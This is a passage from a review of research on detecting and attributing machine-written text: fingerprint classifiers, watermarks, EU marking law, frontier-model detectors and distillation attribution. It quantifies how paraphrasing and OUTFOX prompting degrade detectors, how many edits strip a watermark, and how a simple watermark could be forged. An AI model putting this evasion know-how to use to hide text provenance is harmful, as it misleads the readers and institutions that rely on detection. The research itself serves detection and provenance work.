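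Performance at telling machine from human text held up much better. All five detectors that Ko and colleagues trained on the benchmark had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new model versions, and at least 0.968 when the subjects were new too. These detectors were trained on five model families, whereas the fingerprint classifier in the cross-family test was trained on only one model. Binoculars, which was not trained on the benchmark, scored 0.71 on the older versions and 0.63 on the newer ones.

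### Paraphrasing and surface cues

The preprint tested two ways of evading detection. One was to paraphrase the text with DIPPER, a language model built for that purpose. The other, the OUTFOX attack, uses prompts designed to make a model write essays that fool a detector. The n-gram classifier's F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.761 after paraphrasing, but only to 0.967 under the OUTFOX attack. Paraphrasing probably had the larger effect because DIPPER replaces the words and sentence structure that the classifier counts, while under OUTFOX the original model still writes the essay. With BERT features instead of n-grams, the same kind of classifier kept an F1 of 0.848 after paraphrasing.

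McGovern and colleagues compared these results with two outside detectors, the Deepfake creators' detector and the commercial product GPTZero. Both scored higher after the attacks than before. GPTZero rose from 0.407 on unaltered text to 0.637 after paraphrasing and 0.692 under the OUTFOX attack. Because GPTZero was already failing on unaltered text, the comparison provides little evidence about whether n-grams resist attack better than other methods.

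Still, rewriting by a model can make text easier to detect. Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen model lightly rewrite ChatGPT answers to make them sound more human. AUROC rose in nine of the ten combinations of detector and dataset, and they suggest that the rewriting model adds patterns of its own. They report that the rewrite never lowered AUROC, but their table shows DistilBERT falling from 0.990 to 0.951 on HC3. A second, heavier rewrite brought AUROC below its original level in eight of the ten combinations.

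The most detailed test of what survives is by Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They gave 799 prompts to eight models from different developers or families, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. A simple linear classifier, logistic regression, then had to name the model behind each answer. There was no human text, so this was purely attribution. They compared four kinds of features:

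- Behavioural features describe length, layout, punctuation and repetition.
- Stylometric features combine 17 measures of vocabulary with sequences of one to three POS tags, an idea they took from McGovern and colleagues.
- Lexical features count single words, word pairs and sequences of 3 to 5 characters.
- Semantic features are an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers in which another model represents the text's meaning, along with traces of its wording.

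They also altered the answers in two ways. First, they removed surface cues by cutting up to 15 words from each end and deleting all formatting, capitalization and punctuation. Second, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every sentence while keeping the meaning and approximate length. The table shows accuracy; guessing would give 12.5%.

| Features | Original | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Both |
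|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Stylometric | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Lexical | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Semantic | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Layout and punctuation alone identify the model about half the time, but most of that signal disappears when the surface cues are removed. In the fingerprint paper's ablation, character sequences did better than grammar, and word sequences did worse than both. Here the lexical features, which combine words and characters, are the strongest single kind in every column. Adding the other features helps very little unless the text is paraphrased. Even after both alterations, the classifier is right more than four times as often as random guessing.

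Modarres and colleagues appear to have retrained the classifier on each altered version, so it could learn what each model's text looks like after GPT-4o mini has rewritten it. A real investigator with a single suspicious text would probably do worse, because they wouldn't know which tool, if any, had changed it. Sun and colleagues had also found that models could still be told apart after another model had rephrased, translated or summarised their text.

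### Short texts, narrow tasks and close relatives

Modarres and colleagues found that the classifier was much less accurate on short excerpts than on whole answers. They tested it on paraphrased answers of at least 400 words, without surface cues. Accuracy was about 50% with the whole answer, about 27% with only the last 50 words, and about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle.

The task matters even more. When the classifier was tested on unaltered answers to prompts it had not trained on, its accuracy depended on what the prompts asked for.

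| Task | Accuracy, all features |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

A fingerprint comes from the choices a model makes as it writes, and a model rewriting someone else's passage has few left to make. There were only 40 prompts per task, but the gap between tasks is too large to be chance. The classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku's rewrites but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's. Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when models revised or continued human writing. ATLAS named the right model for only 42% of these mixed texts, though it had been almost perfect on the same collection's ordinary news articles.

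This is a problem for the most obvious use of a detector. McGovern and colleagues point out in both versions of their paper that people seldom use a model to write a whole essay and are more likely to edit a generated paragraph sentence by sentence. They expected such editing to hurt their classifier.

Models from the same family are often hard to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues had the classifier choose between two Llama models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 61% of the time for Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and 72% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Generations therefore differ more than sizes, which fits the results of Ko and colleagues. A shared family fingerprint helps a detector recognise a new model from that family, but makes it difficult to identify which member wrote the text. Some models in the same family are easier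 to distinguish, however, and the classifier was right 94% of the time for two versions of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters.

The fingerprints also appear in other languages. With prompts translated into Persian and Chinese, accuracy on unaltered answers was 86% and 84%, slightly above the English result. But a classifier trained in one language was of limited use in another. Modarres and colleagues left lexical features out of this test because different languages share few words or characters. With the remaining features combined, accuracy was 20% to 39%. With stylometric features alone, it was 15% to 23%, not far above guessing, partly because the part-of-speech tagger was made for English.

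### Where fingerprints come from and whether training removes them

McGovern and colleagues suspected that fingerprints come from a model's training data or architecture. Models in the most uniform families, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, share their data, training method and architecture and differ only in size, so their similarity could come from any of these shared features. BigScience's models are less alike, but they differ in both data and architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause either.

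The paper's best evidence that fingerprints come from training data is the chat version of LLaMA 13B, whose part-of-speech frequencies changed although its architecture did not. This shows that further training can alter a fingerprint, but chat tuning changes the training method as well as the data, so it doesn't show that data alone creates one.

Modarres and colleagues found the same with a much smaller change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 mathematics examples at a time and varied how strongly the new training affected the model. They gave the original and altered models the same general prompts as before. A classifier using only words and characters could tell the altered models' answers from the originals' about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over all strengths.

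In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on identical data and could still tell their outputs apart. Small differences in the training process, such as the random starting values or the order of the data, were enough to make the outputs distinguishable. Training data may explain much of a fingerprint, but it can't be the only cause.

In the preprint, McGovern and colleagues tested whether further training would remove the fingerprints of two LLaMA models and Falcon-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on school essays from OUTFOX. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer, making the preferred one more likely. Here the preferred answers were presumably the human ones. They ran their own classifier, the Longformer detector and DetectGPT on the new output.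 Even after much adjustment, the output did not consistently become harder to detect.

*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* calls the experiment inconclusive and questions whether fingerprints can be removed at all, but elsewhere says that the changes from fine-tuning suggest they can. Three fairly small models and one recipe are not enough to settle the question. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) later lowered detectors' scores by training models for style.

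## Tracing text to its source as marking becomes law

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark text their AI systems generate, and a watermark is one way to do it. Watermarks and fingerprints can both link a text to a model, but they need different things to work.

| | Fingerprint | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation it takes | Nobody's | That of whoever runs the model |
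| What the investigator needs | Sample texts from each suspected model, and comparable human texts | The watermark's rule, or a detector that applies it |
| Secret key | None | The operator can keep the rule secret |
| False-positive rate | Known only from tests on human texts | Set in advance, in theory |
| Effect of editing | Hard to predict | Possible to estimate from the number of changed tokens |

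False positives are easier to predict for a watermark than for a fingerprint, because people who don't know the watermark's rule have no reason to favour its green tokens. About half of their tokens will be green whatever they write. The operator can therefore choose a threshold without collecting any human text, although measured error rates have exceeded the theoretical ones. No theory predicts how often people write a determiner, an adjective and a noun in a row, so an investigator looking for fingerprints has to measure it, and a threshold that works for news may flag too many school essays.

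The effect of editing on a watermark can be calculated. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an average marked text of 200 tokens has about 160 green ones, and the detector flags any text of that length with at least about 128. Each token's colour depends on the token before it, so replacing one token can change two colours, and the new colours are green only half the time. To bring the green count down to 128, an editor would have to change about 107 colours, which takes about 53 scattered replacements, or a quarter of the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the share rises to about 40%. The same calculation can't be done for a fingerprint, because the result depends on which of several thousand counts an edit changes.

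A writing style has no secret key, so anyone who can imitate it can forge it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this on human styles. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked for two comments in that person's style. For 166 of the accounts, the model had said it knew the user and had recognised their real comments. When it then judged its own imitations without being told whom they imitated, it named the target at least once for 74 of these accounts (45%). The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader might be harder to fool. Forging a watermark requires knowing its rule, though a forger may be able to infer a simple one. If the previous token alone determines the green list, someone with enough marked text can count which tokens follow each token unusually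 often.

### What the law covers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. It does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input.

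A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 calls for watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. It also lists "fingerprinting" as an option. Here, the provider computes a short code, similar to a hash, from each output and stores it to check later whether a suspicious text matches. This kind of fingerprinting does not use writing style, and it works only for outputs that the provider has recorded.

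Anthropic now marks Claude's text, but only people who can detect the mark can use it. In December 2026, critics complained that the public still lacked working detectors.

Much text will carry no mark because it predates the rules, is too short, or comes from exempt editing tools. Fingerprints are little help with short or edited text, but they are more useful for long texts from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A watermark like that of Kirchenbauer and colleagues acts when the program chooses each token, so people who run a model on their own computers can skip that step.

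### Asking a frontier model

An investigator with an unmarked text can now ask a language model whether a machine wrote it, instead of training a classifier. ChatGPT failed at this task in 2023, but Desai and colleagues found that the best models of late 2026 match Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector.

Researchers pooled 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They gave each model one document at a time with a fixed prompt, and no web access, examples or further training. The prompt asked the model to list evidence with quotations, then estimate separately how much of the ideas and of the prose came from AI. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram none. This difference is weak evidence for ranking Pangram higher, because even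 zero errors in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.03%.

These false-positive rates apply to English texts of known human authorship. Desai and colleagues left out about 2,000 human documents, mostly because they suspected machine translation. They also tested Carbon on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026. It flagged 78% of those that Pangram labelled AI and 0.5% of those that Pangram labelled human. Nobody knows which articles AI wrote, so either detector could be wrong where they disagree. Edited text was also harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Carbon recognised the prose as AI in 81% of cases, though some of these edits had changed only about 2% of the words.

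One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind. Pangram Labs gave the team credits to use its detector, and Google funded one of the authors. Pangram has little to gain from a finding that general-purpose models match its detector, but Google has an interest in Gemini's result.

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then had to name the source without a list of candidates. The table shows how often they named the right lab.

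| Model used as detector | Texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Texts from eight other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The high figures in the first column don't measure how often an answer is right, which is what an investigator needs to know. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, because it also attributed many texts by other companies' models to those labs. These percentages depend on the mix of texts, and real traffic probably contains a larger share from the big three. Still, the other eight labs include makers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, whose text is among the most likely to lack a watermark. Prompting is therefore least reliable where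 the law leaves the largest gap. It also rarely identifies the exact model; Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

### What a small classifier still offers

Accuracy alone is now little reason to choose an n-gram classifier for judging single texts, but the method has practical advantages. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, at standard prices. A program that counts n-grams runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing, without sending the text to an outside company. It will also give the same text the same score next year, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model.

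McGovern and colleagues also describe classification by fingerprints as explainable. An expert can trace a score through the decision trees to the counts that produced it. That explains little to a student, though, because the strongest features were short strings of characters.

Frontier models explain their verdicts in plain language, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The dates apparently had little influence on its verdicts.

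McGovern and colleagues encourage anyone who releases a detection dataset to test a simple classifier on it. If counting letters is enough to separate the human and machine texts, a neural detector's high score on the same data is little evidence that it can do anything harder.

### Finding a model's teacher

Fingerprints can also help show which model another was trained on. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models' answers to train competing models, but a released model doesn't come with a record of its training data. An investigator can ask the model as many questions as needed, and so can draw evidence from many answers instead of one short text.

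Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, do this with POS n-grams. Their method, SCOUT, gives the same prompts to the student and to every candidate teacher, then counts sequences of three to five tags in each answer. Averaging a candidate's counts over all prompts gives its profile. SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, since these say little about who taught the student. The distance between model M's answer to prompt i and the profile of candidate T is

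δᵢ(M, T) = 1 − cos(counts in M's answer, profile of T).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of counts have the same proportions and 0 when they share no pattern.

The smallest distance doesn't necessarily reveal the teacher, because a candidate with an average style is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore measures how far the other candidates are from T. If μᵢ(T) is their mean distance on prompt i and σ(T) is the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts, the score for student S is

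Z(S, T) = average over i of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T).

SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student's average distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.50 from A and 0.36 from B, and both standard deviations are 0.05. Then Z is −2 for A and −0.2 for B. Although the student is closer to B, the other candidates are too, so SCOUT picks A. If the two lowest scores are too close together, SCOUT can return no answer.

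Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. Other developers had trained the twelve further, ten of them without any new R1 answers. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve on each of four sets of prompts, and correctly did not identify it as the teacher of the two Qwen models as they were before distillation. An earlier classifier, which also used POS n-grams but judged each answer separately, got nine of the twelve right on mathematics prompts and only one on conversation prompts. Because all twelve models had the same teacher and came from the same two parents, this is narrower evidence than twelve independent successes. Jang and colleagues also caution that the method may not distinguish between candidate teachers that are successive releases or were distilled from one another.

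Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, can also identify a distilled model's teacher, using token probabilities instead of n-grams. They tested it on six distilled models, two each with GPT, Claude and Gemini as teachers. It attributed between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the right family. The two students of GPT were built on different base models, which suggests that ATLAS was detecting the teacher's style.

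Ko and colleagues then applied it to models with no known teacher. It attributed 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 85% of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6's to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. They present these figures as resemblances and do not assume distillation took place.

That caution is justified, because ATLAS could label a text only as GPT, Claude, Gemini or none of them. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 could name any lab, and it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of Kimi K2.6 texts. A model can resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own. It may also have learned some of Claude's habits from the web, where one estimate they cite puts the AI-generated share of good-quality text at 31% in August 2026.

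The case is stronger for the next version, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 never attributed its texts to Moonshot, and the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of them to Claude. They also found some habits typical of Claude, such as dry wit, far more often in K3 than in earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had separately accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. A change of style between versions, together with outside evidence of this kind, is more informative than resemblance alone.

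### Accusing a writer

Most people who use a detector want to know whether a particular person wrote a particular text. How often they accuse the wrong person depends on how common machine text is. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, with all ten Deepfake domains mixed, the classifier of McGovern and colleagues had a recall of 0.91 for both human and machine text. If 100 of 1,000 submitted texts were machine-written, it would catch 91 of them and flag 81 human texts, so 47% of its flags would be wrong. If half of the submissions were machine-written, only 9% of its flags would be wrong, so the reliability of a flag can differ greatly from one class to another.

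At the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon on their benchmarks, the first example would produce 97 correct flags and an average of about 0.1 false ones. A school can't assume its own essays would give the same rates.

In the preprint's ethics statement, McGovern and colleagues warn that high average accuracy doesn't justify confidence in a judgment about a single text. They discourage teachers from trusting any classifier's prediction until researchers know more about how much confidence individual predictions deserve.

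A detector's score also depends on the instructions the model was given. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) examined this with 1,882 Russian documents. Models from four families carried out 45 writing tasks under three kinds of instruction, ranging from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko compared texts by the same model on the same task, so that only the wording of the instruction differed, and scored them with a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, a zero-shot method and a language model acting as judge. Changing the wording made the texts score as less machine-like on the first three measures but more machine-like with the judge.

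This comparison shows that detectors can disagree even about the direction of a change. It used only machine texts, so it doesn't measure how often a strict template would get a human writer accused. Kirichenko also found that, in the typical test, a text's source alone was enough to separate the human and machine documents perfectly. A classifier trained on such a collection could score well by recognising websites and file formats. In another test, he removed the emphasis markers but left the words unchanged. This changed where the software separated headings from prose, and every model the test applied to switched from a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".
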